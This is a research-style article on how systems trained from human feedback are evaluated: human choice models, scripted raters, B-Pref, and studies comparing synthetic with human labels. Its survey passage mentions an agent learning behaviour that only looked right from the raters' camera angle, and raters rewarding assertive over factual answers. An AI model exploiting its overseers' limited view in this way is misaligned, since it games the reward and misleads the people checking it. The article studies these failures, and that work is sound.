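# Human-centred evaluation of systems that learn from human feedback

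## How systems learn from feedback and where they assume a model of the person

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns what to do from people's feedback rather than from a goal that a programmer wrote in advance. Feedback is any signal a person gives the system about what to do or how well it did, such as a rating, a comparison, a correction or a demonstration. Companies train chat assistants this way, and researchers have used the same methods on simulated robots and video games. The methods are useful because many goals are easy to recognise but very hard to specify. For example, most people can tell which of two attempts at scrambling an egg went better, even though nobody has a formula for a well-scrambled egg.

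A system that learns from human feedback never has direct access to what a person wants. It receives clicks and scores, and its designers have to assume how people's wishes produce them. This assumption is called the human model. If it does not match how people really give feedback, a problem known as misspecification, the system can learn the wrong thing from feedback given in good faith. Human-centred evaluation tests such systems with real participants and measures how the people and the system affect each other: how much effort giving feedback takes, what people understand, and whether they get what they want.

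### The training loop

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari video games, using a loop that many later methods share in outline. A policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions, runs in its environment while its behaviour is recorded. The policy is random at the start, so the early recordings are mostly flailing. Software then cuts the recordings into short segments, one to two seconds long in this study, and shows two of them to a human rater. The rater picks the better segment, marks the two as equally good, or declares them impossible to compare, in which case the pair is dropped from the data. Most of the raters were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they took three to five seconds on an average pair.

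The raters' choices are used to train a reward model, a function that predicts how highly a rater would value a behaviour. Training adjusts the function until the segments that raters chose tend to receive higher totals than the ones they rejected. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, which improves a policy by trial and error, then changes the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible. Raters compare new pairs drawn from the changed policy's behaviour, and the process repeats. In the 2017 study, these stages ran at the same time. The loop is the same for a chat assistant, except that the rater reads a prompt and compares two written responses.

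Collecting comparisons throughout training matters because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what it learned from. Christiano and colleagues tried gathering all the comparisons at the start, with a program making the choices instead of human raters. Some of the resulting Pong agents avoided losing points but never scored, repeating the same rally instead.

Raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. For the rest, the policy learned only from the reward model's predictions, so a mistake in interpreting the raters' choices affects training well beyond the clips they saw.

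### The Boltzmann model

To learn from a choice, the designers need a rule for how likely a person was to make it. The usual one is the Boltzmann model: people choose the better option with a probability that rises smoothly with its advantage in reward. For two options A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the total reward of A, and β (beta), the rationality parameter, sets how consistently people choose the better option. For pairs, the rule is also called the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If A's total reward is 1 higher than the alternative's, the probability of choosing A is 50% when β = 0, 73% when β = 1, and 99.3% when β = 5.

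Fitting a reward model means using the formula to infer rewards from raters' choices. Suppose β is 1 and the current model gives A a reward 1 higher than B's, so it predicts a 73% chance that the rater picks A. If the rater picks A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the rater picks B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training lowers r(A) and raises r(B). Over thousands of choices, the rewards settle where the total penalty is smallest.

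*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the model of choice behind the rule. Each option has some value for the person, who perceives that value with a random error and picks whichever option looks best at that moment. If the errors have a Gumbel distribution, the rule follows exactly. Other distributions give other rules, and this one prevailed partly because its closed form makes the training mathematics easy.

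The rule also applies beyond pairs. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed that demonstrations, comparisons, and even pushing a robot away or switching it off count as choices a person makes, often implicitly, with reward in mind. An emergency stop, for instance, is a choice between letting the robot carry on and freezing it where it stands. A single model of the person then covers nearly every kind of feedback, which is elegant but means that one error in the model could affect all of them.

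The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward difference. A rater with β = 2 and a difference of 1 behaves the same as a rater with β = 1 and a difference of 2, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that estimating β requires a calibration task for which the experimenter already knows the reward. Without one, researchers commonly leave β at 1.

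The learner also extracts information from people's mistakes. If raters prefer A to B nine times in ten but A to C only six times in ten, the fitted rewards will put C much closer to A than B is. A rater who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of the options, not how far apart they are. This works as long as mistakes come from closeness in value. If raters slip because they are tired or the clip was confusing, the fitted rewards will understate how strongly they prefer one option to the other.

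The formula also has no term for who the rater is, how long they have been rating, what they saw just before, or how hard the two clips are to make out. It also implies that errors disappear once the difference in reward is large enough. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the difference. This is a sensible fix, but it adds another assumption about people.

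### Three jobs for one formula

In a typical experiment, the human model can appear in three places. The learner uses it to interpret choices, as above. The same formula can also generate choices without a person, using a reward function that the experimenter already knows. This makes it a scripted rater, a program that computes feedback from a known reward function. The experimenter then also uses the known reward to measure success, since a policy that has learned well from the feedback should score highly on it.

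Christiano and colleagues state the condition for this last step: if a reward function generates the person's preferences, the agent should score well on that function. The condition holds by construction when the rater is scripted, but it might not hold when the rater is a person. For example, the standard robot tasks subtract reward for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Raters watching a video cannot see torque, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty, because a reward function that included it would have poorly represented the raters' preferences. Some goals have no existing reward function to score the agent against. In under an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, and the evidence of success is a video of the robot doing them.

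A recent language-model experiment from Google DeepMind combines all three jobs. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the number of comparisons needed for training. Their learner interprets each choice using the Bradley–Terry formula. The choices come from a simulator, a large reward model that the team trained on real human feedback. The simulator scores both responses, the same formula converts the scores into a probability, and the choice is drawn at random according to that probability. They measured success by a win rate, the average of the simulator's preference probabilities over 1,000 prompts the learner had not seen. By this measure, their method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a conventional method that used 200,000.

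The comparison between the two methods is fair, since both used the same simulator, but the tenfold saving may not hold with people. Asghari and colleagues argue that it probably would, because the simulator is much larger than the models in training and its choices are correspondingly complex. That is a reasonable point about what the simulator values, but it doesn't address how values lead to choices. Every simulated answer followed exactly the rule that the learner used to decode it, without the boredom that can affect human raters.

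### What the human model takes for granted

Four assumptions sit inside the usual set-up, and people could violate any one of them while satisfying the others.

1. People compare segments by summed reward. The r(A) in the formula is a total over the clip, so a good moment counts the same at the beginning as at the end. Christiano and colleagues note that this treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen. A rival proposal, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe, is that people judge by regret, meaning how far each action fell short of the best one available. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, offers a small hint of trouble. In one kind of comparison most of its five volunteers preferred the segment with the lower total, because high-scoring movement can look clumsy, and they did so with the totals displayed on the screen. It is an anecdote from a tiny group, but it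 goes against the direction in which the display would have pushed them.

2. Feedback describes behaviour. The learner treats a choice of A as a report that A was better. A rater may instead be trying to teach, and favour a failed jump over a competent shuffle because the jump is a step towards the backflip they have in mind. Kaufmann and colleagues call the first sort of feedback literal and the second pedagogical. The click is the same in both cases, and the right conclusion to draw from it is different.

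3. Answers express a stable preference. On this view the preference exists before the question, and the question merely uncovers it. Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research to the contrary, in which people often construct a preference while answering, so that wording, order and earlier examples help to shape it. Fatigue and boredom add their own drift over a long session.

4. People can judge what they see. Torque is a mild case, because the experimenters knew that it was invisible. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a worse one, an agent that learned behaviour which looked right only from the camera angle that the raters had. With text, raters tend to favour an assertive answer over a factual one, since checking facts takes outside help. Asghari and colleagues expect the problem to grow: as responses become more complex, they write, comparing them becomes too hard for people, and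 they suggest that AI systems help to frame the comparison.

The first two concern what a single click means, and the last two concern whether the person has anything reliable to communicate. If the person does not, interpreting clicks better will not help.

### Algorithm-centred and human-centred evaluation

A high benchmark score cannot show whether these assumptions hold if the benchmark was built on them. In *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018) distinguish algorithm-centred evaluation, which measures only properties of the algorithm, such as accuracy or reward obtained, from human-centred evaluation, which examines the people and what the system does for them. They applied both to EvoGraphDice, their own tool for exploring large datasets, which proposes new scatterplots based on users' scores for earlier ones. To evaluate the algorithm,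 they measured whether the search converged, how varied its proposals were, and how often its predicted scores agreed with the users' scores. For the human-centred evaluation, they studied which search strategies people followed and which plots they visited. In a separate study, they asked whether experts could learn the tool, use it to find what they already knew about their data, and form new hypotheses.

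The agreement measure is algorithm-centred even though it needed human participants, so having participants does not make a study human-centred. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which introduces a method for learning from ratings, reports both kinds of result from one small experiment. Eight participants rated segments of simulated robot movement. Policies trained on their ratings with the new method earned higher returns than a rival method achieved with the same ratings, which is an algorithm-centred result. The participants also rated their workload at 2.05 on a standard questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7, which is a human-centred result. Neither result measures whether the participants would have been happy with the robot that their ratings produced.

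Thorough evaluation with people is uncommon. Boukhelifa and colleagues reviewed 19 papers from visualisation and human-computer interaction, fields where one would expect an interest in users, and found that most evaluated only one aspect of the system. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a count by Muslimani and Taylor, who found that fewer than half of the preference-based reinforcement learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had any validation with people other than the authors.

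Lindner and El-Assady (2022) wrote in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that most assumptions about how people reason, interact and communicate had remained "unchallenged" for lack of effective human-centred evaluations. They cite *A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (2021), by Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, which only partly supports the claim because it draws on visualisation and human-computer interaction rather than reinforcement learning. Muslimani and Taylor's count is more relevant, but it is also limited because it covers who took part in the studies, not what the studies measured.

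Lindner and El-Assady want human models to be personal, contextual and dynamic. The Boltzmann model with a fixed β is none of these. A conscientious rater may judge the same behaviour differently from a casual one, and a novice who cannot demonstrate a task may still be able to evaluate it. A doctor may weigh a medical system's output more carefully than the average user weighs a phone assistant's. People also change during the interaction as they learn what the system can do and as their energy and motivation vary.

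Lindner and El-Assady's position paper poses eighteen research questions and reports no experiment. Few would dispute that people are not perfectly rational, but a false model of them can still be good enough, as the success of feedback training for language models suggests. The argument therefore needs evidence about which departures from the formula change what a system learns. Lindner and El-Assady see B-Pref, a benchmark whose simulated raters are programmed to make mistakes, as a promising step, but they object that its designers did not base those mistakes on human data.

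They also acknowledge that the simple models persist because such models keep the learning problem tractable. Even the smallest step towards a personal model, a separate β for each rater, requires either a calibration task with a known reward or the assumption that all the raters want the same thing. Letting β vary with fatigue and setting would require still more feedback from the people whose time these methods are supposed to save.

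## Scripted raters and why most methods are tested on them

Researchers can avoid most of that cost by replacing the person with a program. They pick a task that already has a reward function, such as making a simulated robot walk, and hide the function from the learner. Whenever the learner submits two segments for comparison, the program adds up the true reward over each and chooses the one with the larger total.

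Suppose segment 1 earns rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 over its four steps, and segment 2 earns 0, 0, 1 and 1. The totals are 3 and 2, so a perfect scripted rater chooses segment 1. It would still choose segment 1 if the totals were 3 and 2.99, and its thousandth answer is as reliable as its first.

Other kinds of feedback have scripted versions too. For ratings, the program can report a segment's total. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) reports that researchers in early work on language systems often generated feedback by measuring how closely a system's output matched a reference answer in a dataset people had labelled.

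### B-Pref and its imperfect raters

A perfect rater is unrealistic, as Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, argued when they built a benchmark around imperfect ones. B-Pref has four simulated robot tasks and a scripted rater with five adjustable features: skipped queries, ties, myopia, random choice and mistakes. For each pair of segments, the program works through these steps:

1. It skips the pair if neither segment's total reward reaches a set threshold. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
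2. It declares a tie if the two totals differ by less than another threshold. The learner then counts the answer as half a vote for each segment.
3. Otherwise, it scores both segments, giving later steps more weight if the rater is myopic. The last step counts in full, the step before it counts γ (gamma, a discount between 0 and 1) times as much, the step before that γ² times as much, and so on.
4. It chooses between the segments using the Boltzmann model, with these scores in place of the plain totals. A very large β makes the higher score win every time.
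5. It flips the answer with probability ε (epsilon), to imitate an accidental error.

In the example above, a discount of 0.5 gives the four steps weights of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Segment 1 now scores 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.875, and segment 2 scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so a myopic rater with no other flaw prefers segment 2. If β is 1, the rater chooses segment 2 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.625)), about 65%. Adding a 10% error rate lowers this to 0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 35%, or about 62%.

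Lee and colleagues tested these features one at a time to see the effect of each. They used a perfect rater and five others that each departed from it in one way. The randomly choosing rater had a β of 1, the myopic rater had a discount of 0.9, and the mistaken rater flipped 10% of its answers.

These settings are hard to interpret on their own because their effects depend on the segment length and the size of the task's rewards. A discount of 0.9 is mild in the four-step example, where the rater would still prefer segment 1. But Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used segments of 50 steps, about two seconds of video. Over that length, the same discount puts almost two-thirds of the weight on the last ten steps, or 0.4 seconds. If one segment earns 0.1 more per step over 50 steps, a rater with β = 1 chooses it 99% of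 the time, but would choose it only 62% of the time if the task's rewards were ten times smaller.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods with these raters. Both methods did fairly well when the rater was perfect, declared ties or skipped pairs, but often did poorly when the rater gave wrong answers, whether through random choice or flips.

The poor performance with random choice comes from noise, which more comparisons would average out. It cannot come from misspecification, because both methods assume the Boltzmann model and this rater obeys it exactly. More comparisons would not correct the error caused by myopia. In the example, segment 1 is better by 1, but if the myopic rater with β = 1 judged the same pair thousands of times, the learner would become more and more confident that segment 2 is better by 0.625.

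### Why researchers use scripted raters

Muslimani and Taylor were able to test their method much more extensively with scripted raters than with people. To reduce the number of comparisons a learner needs, they first trained its reward model to give random behaviour a low reward. With scripted raters, they tested this on nine robot tasks in combination with four existing methods, and ran each experiment five times. They tested it with people on only two simple tasks, chosen because they needed few comparisons, and in combination with one method. Each session still took between an hour and an hour and a half and produced fewer than 100 comparisons. One of B-Pref's analyses, by contrast, allowed 2,000 comparisons per run.

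Researchers need many runs because the same reinforcement learning method can succeed or fail depending on the random numbers it starts from. *DQN-TAMER* (2018), which introduces a method for learning from people's reactions, including their facial expressions, reports averages over 30 runs with simulated observers. Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs for each scripted test on their simulated robots but had only one run with human feedback. An author gave that feedback on two of the eight robot tasks because the team was short of time.

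People also change from one experiment to the next. Bignold and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* that participants learn how the task and the agent behave, and may also get tired or lose interest. If the same person trains two agents in turn, the second agent's trainer has more experience and perhaps less energy or interest. An experimenter can reset a scripted rater after every run, and can change one trait, such as its accuracy, while keeping everything else the same.

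Scripted raters also have a known reward function, so researchers can measure a trained policy's performance against it. A human participant's reward function is unknown, which is one reason Lee and colleagues gave for building their benchmark without real raters. They took the true reward that a policy collected after training on a scripted rater's comparisons and divided it by the amount collected by an agent trained directly on the true reward. A result of 1 means that the two performed equally well.

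Scripted raters only work for tasks that someone has already specified, but learning from feedback is most useful for goals that nobody can write down. Bignold and colleagues accept this limit. They describe results from simulated users as indicative and recommend using simulated users in early development, followed by human trials once the agent is stable.

In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues (2023) also want synthetic feedback to stay a core part of testing, because it allows many cheap experiments and fair comparisons between methods. But they consider it insufficient on its own. It leaves out fatigue, distraction, delays and disagreement between raters, as well as how hard each kind of feedback is to give, since a program can produce any kind without effort.

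Muslimani and Taylor's tests of numerical ratings show why this last omission can matter. Their scripted rater gave the exact total reward of each 50-step segment. With as few as 60 of these ratings, their method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but no person could rate a segment that precisely. They also tested a rival method, Deep TAMER, which uses a score for every step, and gave it 50 times as many scores to keep the comparison fair. That is reasonable in a simulation, but a person would have had to score 3,000 steps instead of 60 segments.

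### The circularity problem

As the previous section described, a scripted rater often makes its choices with the same formula that the learner uses to interpret them. A good score then shows that the learner can recover a goal from a limited number of choices, provided its model of how people choose is correct. The score cannot show whether that model is correct, because no person made any of the choices, and it would be just as high if real people picked clips by their background colour.

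A perfect rater has the same problem, because it is the Boltzmann model with an extremely large β. *Preference Transformer* (2023), which proposes a more flexible model of how people judge segments, acknowledges that its scripted rater is a special case of the preference model it assumes. It also warns that tests with scripted raters can be misleading.

Rival models of human judgement can pass such tests equally well. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes a scripted rater that compares two actions available at the same moment. The rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, applied to each action's advantage, meaning how its expected total reward compares with that of the best policy. This is closer to judging by regret than by summed reward. An experimenter could script either kind of rater and build a learner to match. If both learners succeeded, the results would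 not be evidence of which rule people follow.

B-Pref partly avoids the circularity of testing a learner on a scripted rater that fits the learner's own assumptions. The learner always assumes the plain Boltzmann model, even when the rater is myopic or makes mistakes. B-Pref therefore tests robustness to misspecification, but only to the kinds its designers included.

A circular test can also be too harsh, so a method that fails with an ideal rater may still work with people. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give an example in *Asking Smarter Questions*. They studied a robot arm that learns, among other tasks, how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. The robot first learns from demonstrations, then asks for comparisons to settle whatever the demonstrations left unclear. It can introduce its questions with an explanation of what to focus on, such as the distance to the laptop.

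In the simulated tests, the scripted person followed the learner's own version of the Boltzmann model, which has a separate β for each feature of the task. The scripted person gave full attention to every feature unless there was an explanation, in which case it ignored the features that the explanation didn't name. When Merker and colleagues added explanations to the standard method, its performance levelled off at a lower level than without them in all four settings.

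They then ran the coffee task with 12 participants. Each participant answered ten comparisons in each of two versions of the task, with and without explanations and with two different starting estimates of the reward. This time, explanations clearly improved what the robot learned, averaged over the two starting estimates. A likely reason is that the scripted person already had perfect attention, so an explanation could only take information away. The real participants found the questions easier to answer when they knew what to look for.

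The study is small, and it scored the robot against a reward function the experimenters chose, not against what the participants wanted. The paper's other proposal, a better starting estimate, helped in both the simulation and the study. But someone who had seen only the simulated results might well have dropped the explanations from the standard method.

### Where B-Pref's errors come from

Lindner and El-Assady objected that the mistakes B-Pref's raters make did not come from human data, and B-Pref's citations support this. Lee and colleagues cite a handbook of cognitive science and a paper on irrational demonstrators for the general claim that people are irrational. They cite no research on cognitive biases for the particular flaws they chose, and no measurements for the size of those flaws. They justify myopia, for example, by suggesting that a rater may remember the end of a clip better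 than the beginning. This is plausible, but B-Pref gives no evidence for whether the right discount is 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps none of their raters matches real behaviour exactly.

Bignold and colleagues describe an alternative that bases the simulated user's behaviour on observations of real users. If real users took action A in 40% of cases, the simulated user does too. They also adopt three principles from research on spoken dialogue systems. A simulated user should do only what the intended user would do, be capable of everything that user might do, and vary as real users vary, including the occasional odd response. These standards are sensible, but checking a scripted rater against them requires data on how real raters behave.

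*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that human raters gave wrong answers in 5% to 10% of comparisons, so B-Pref's 10% mistake rate is at the upper end of a realistic range. However, B-Pref's mistaken rater is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a close one, whereas people might make more mistakes on pairs that are confusing to watch. In the Atari experiments, mistakes at these rates had little effect on most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

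B-Pref also leaves out flaws that other researchers had already simulated. The simulated observers in *DQN-TAMER* responded late, stayed silent at random and eventually stopped giving feedback, whereas B-Pref's raters always answer at once and never leave. None of B-Pref's raters gives the same response regardless of the question, a habit familiar from survey research.

B-Pref's most important limitation is that all its raters have a fixed reward function, which they evaluate perfectly before any errors are introduced. Its myopia setting relaxes the assumption that people add up reward evenly over a clip, but no setting represents a rater who is trying to teach, one whose preferences form while answering, or one who cannot see what matters.

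### How often researchers test with people

The best evidence on this question is Muslimani and Taylor's count, mentioned in the previous section. Of the 45 studies they list, 22 had tested with people other than their authors and 23 had not. A 2023 paper by Metcalf and colleagues appears in both groups, so "about half" is a safer summary than Muslimani and Taylor's "fewer than 50%".

Muslimani and Taylor did not sample studies at random, but found them through web searches and citations of two popular papers. Their count excludes papers that had appeared only as preprints and work on language models, the field where human feedback is now best known.

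Most of the tests with people were small. Of the 22 studies, 18 report their number of participants, with a median of 19 and a maximum of 143. Only 41% of the 22 included any non-experts. A study also counts as having tested with people if it ran one modest human experiment alongside dozens of simulated ones, and Metcalf and colleagues have described earlier human tests as cursory. This helps explain how *PrefCLM* (2024) can say that most existing work trains its systems with scripted raters, even though about half of the studies in the count involved outside participants.

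Some researchers give more weight to results from human raters than to scripted tests. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), for example, includes scripted tests only for reference and treats its results with human raters as more realistic. *RIME* (2024), at the other extreme, introduces a method for learning from unreliable preferences and tests it on scripted raters taken from Lee and colleagues. Muslimani and Taylor list the paper among the studies without outside participants. A method designed to cope with human error can therefore be published after tests on simulated errors that another research team designed.

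Papers from 2026 vary in the same way:

| Paper | Who or what gave the feedback |
|---|---|
| *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* | A Bradley–Terry formula, for the benchmark labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | A reward model trained on human feedback |
| Merker and colleagues | A scripted person, then 12 participants |
| *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* | Simulated ratings, then human participants on two tasks |

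These four papers are examples and do not give a measured rate for 2026. Muslimani and Taylor also co-wrote the last one, so its inclusion of a test with people is less surprising.

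## What happens when scripted raters are replaced by people

The most direct check on a scripted rater is to train the same learner twice, once on the program's answers and once on people's. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) did this at Apple with about 2,000 participants in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning? It's Complicated*, and the results did not give a simple yes or no.

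The learner had to make a simulated two-legged figure stand, walk or run. Metcalf and colleagues collected feedback in ten rounds of 200 pairs of segments each, 20,000 training steps apart. Fifty participants judged each pair after reading a description of the task. They could pick either segment, call the two equal, or say they couldn't tell. The majority's answer became the label. The team discarded any pair that most participants could not judge, which removed at most 27 pairs in a round. The reward model then learned from 100 of the remaining pairs. In total, 2,033 participants from 46 countries gave around 280,000 answers.

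The scripted rater was perfect. The team scored each policy against a reference policy trained directly on the known reward function, at the same point in training. As in B-Pref, a score of 1 means the two did equally well.

| Stage of training | Feedback from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After one round | Scripted rater | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
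| Up to the last round | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to the last round | Scripted rater | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round | Scripted rater | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

After one round, people's labels gave the better policy on all three tasks. The 1.01 for running is less impressive than it looks, because the reference policy had also had little time to learn. Over the whole feedback period, though, the two kinds of feedback gave almost the same results. Once the feedback stopped, the policies trained on scripted labels did better, most of all on standing.

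### Why people did better at first

The early result is surprising because the scripted labels came from the same reward function that supplied the scores. In the first round, both kinds of rater judged identical pairs, so only the labels can explain the difference. The human majority's label matched the scripted one on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Agreement was lowest for running, but so was the difference in scores, so two sets of labels can disagree often and still produce similar policies.

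Some of the mismatches were ties. The scripted rater never declared one, so every tie from the participants counted as a disagreement. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that these ties are why people's labels worked better. This makes sense for early training, when both segments show mostly random movement. The scripted rater picks a winner however close the segments' total rewards are, and the learner treats that choice like any other win. A tie moves the two predicted rewards closer together, which is more accurate when the totals are close.

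Another of their results fits this explanation. When they trained only on the 100 pairs with the most agreement among participants, the score for walking was 0.56, compared with 0.87 for a random selection. Training only on the pairs with the least agreement gave 0.49. Standing showed the same pattern, but in running the random selection did about as well as the high-agreement one. The learner seems to need a mixture of clear and doubtful cases, so removing the doubtful ones to clean the data may make it worse.

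Random errors are a poor imitation of human disagreement, but *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses them to make a scripted rater more like a person, altering 16% or 28% of its labels. Metcalf and colleagues' participants disagreed with a scripted rater on 25% to 42% of first-round pairs, and their disagreements improved the policy, which random changes would be very unlikely to do.

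### Why people's policies fell behind

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people become less able to guide a policy as it gets close to the target behaviour. If both segments show a figure walking reasonably well, most people may not be able to tell which is better.

Their data on agreement only partly support this. They measured agreement between participants with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. It rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. We would expect agreement to fall or ties to increase if people had found the later pairs harder. Ties did become more common again partway through training for walking and running, but they kept falling for standing, which had by far the largest gap in scores.

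People may instead have wanted something different from what the reward function measures. On the standing task, participants agreed with each other on most pairs by the eighth round, yet over all of training their labels matched the scripted rater's less often than on the other two tasks. This would fit a shared idea of good standing that differed from what the function rewards, but it would also fit a shared mistake, such as missing something that is hard to see on video.

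On the walking task, a higher score would not have shown that the figure had learned to walk. Metcalf and colleagues published frames from a policy that people had taught to walk, and in one of them both feet are off the ground, so the figure is running. Policies trained on people's labels still averaged 0.80 on the walking reward, so the function apparently gives plenty of credit for running. But participants had been asked to judge walking, so the policy didn't do what the instructions described.

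The timing suggests a further explanation. The gap opened only after the last round of feedback, while the policy trained for another 310,000 steps. Metcalf and colleagues think the reward model trained on people's labels was worse at handling the unfamiliar behaviour that followed. A few later rounds of feedback might have narrowed the gap, whether or not people's preferences matched the reward function.

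An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing people the finished policies and asking which one stands or walks better. If they preferred the policies trained on scripted labels, their own feedback had not conveyed what they wanted. If they preferred the ones trained on people's labels, the score was measuring the wrong thing.

Metcalf and colleagues argue that their results justify using scripted raters to develop methods and to ablate them (remove parts to see which ones matter). They also caution that conclusions about performance after the final round may not carry over to people. The caution is well supported, but the experiment does not fully support the justification, because developing a method means choosing between alternatives and they trained only one learning method. Their results show that scripted and human feedback can take one learner to similar scores for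 much of its training, but cannot show whether both kinds of feedback would lead to the same choice among several learners.

### Whether people and programs pick the same winner

*Preference Transformer* compares three reward models on feedback from scripted raters and from people. The simplest model scores each step on its own. The second, built on an LSTM network, also takes account of earlier steps. The third, which the paper introduces, does this too and learns to give some steps more weight than others. Each row below gives averages over four datasets. The maze and locomotion scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert, and the robot-arm scores are success rates.

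| Task group | Feedback from | Step-by-step model | LSTM model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Scripted rater | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Maze | People | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Locomotion | Scripted rater | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Locomotion | People | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Scripted rater | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | People | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

On the maze and robot-arm tasks, the three models rank in the same order with scripted and human feedback. On locomotion, a researcher using only the scripted rater would have chosen the LSTM model, but the new model does best with human feedback. This disagreement is weak evidence against the scripted rater because it depends on a single dataset, in which the standard deviation across eight runs was around 30 points or more. Without that dataset, the new model does best on locomotion with both kinds of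 feedback.

Replacing scripted raters with people widens the new model's lead more than it changes the order of the models. In the maze, the new model scores 11 points higher than the LSTM model with scripted feedback and 25 points higher with people's feedback. The two older models score lower in every group when people replace the program, while the new one stays within about four points of its scripted score.

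*Preference Transformer* also measured how often the human and scripted choices agreed, and describes the disagreement as "quite high" on every task. In one maze example, the scripted rater chose a segment in which a four-legged robot got closer to the goal but ended up on its back, while the human rater chose the one in which the robot stayed upright. The paper warns that scripted tests can mislead, partly because of cases like this.

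The disagreement is less striking because the human raters were the paper's own authors, whose written instructions were to mark down a robot that had fallen over, even if it was nearer the goal. The reward function did not account for falls. The study is good evidence that a standard reward function can omit something experts care about, but it shows little about how people without such instructions would judge the same segments.

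The paper also reports a small version of the test that Metcalf and colleagues' results suggest is needed. The evaluators compared unlabelled maze runs from agents trained with different reward models and preferred the runs from the new model. Their preference matched the scores in this case, but they had designed the winning method themselves.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the locomotion labels from that earlier work and added robot-arm labels from four people without a robotics background. Its method averaged 78.6 with scripted feedback and 75.5 with human feedback, but on one walking dataset its score dropped from 108.1 to 90.8. All three reward models in *Preference Transformer* scored between 108 and 111 on that dataset with either kind of feedback, so a scripted test alone would have made all four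 methods look equally good. The two papers used different training set-ups, which makes the comparison rough, but it suggests that the same human labels can hurt one method without hurting another.

### Eight participants and a small gap

The ratings experiment in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* gives a more favourable picture of simulated feedback. Its eight participants rated very unevenly. They chose their own scales, which ranged from 4 to 12 levels, and some used a level for just one clip. They also often gave different ratings to clips that had earned nearly the same reward, which would rarely happen with simulated ratings.

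Even so, policies trained on people's ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ones in the task where the paper plots both, a robot arm reaching for a target. The new method also beat its rival with people's ratings, as it had with simulated ones. On a hopping task with people's ratings, its average return was 1,410, compared with 724 for the rival.

Part of the reason is that the method uses only the order of the ratings. It trains a separate reward model for each person, so one participant's 3 need not mean the same as another's. The experiment also made the task easier in ways that a crowd study might not. Participants practised first and could skip clips they were unsure about. For the hopping task, they received a ranking of the behaviours they would see, from falling over immediately to several hops in a row. They rated a fixed set of clips, recorded while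 an agent learned the task from its true reward, and did not have to guide a policy as it changed. Seven of the eight participants had a background in computing, including three in reinforcement learning.

Eight people are enough to show that a method can work with human ratings and to reveal a large difference between two methods, particularly if both learn from the same ratings, as they did here. They are too few to show that a method works for nearly everyone. If one person in ten gives ratings in a way that breaks the method, a random group of eight would include nobody like that 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Even if the method succeeds with all eight, it could still fail for up to about 31% of people, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes a random sample of the people who would use the system, and a group made up largely of computing graduates is unlikely to be one.

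A small average gap doesn't show that simulated and human ratings are interchangeable. With so few participants, a study could easily miss a moderate difference, and the average could hide one person whose ratings worked badly.

### Simulated partners

Some systems learn by working alongside a person, so researchers need a simulated partner whose actions affect what the system does next, instead of a scripted rater. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and earn points by making and serving onion soup.

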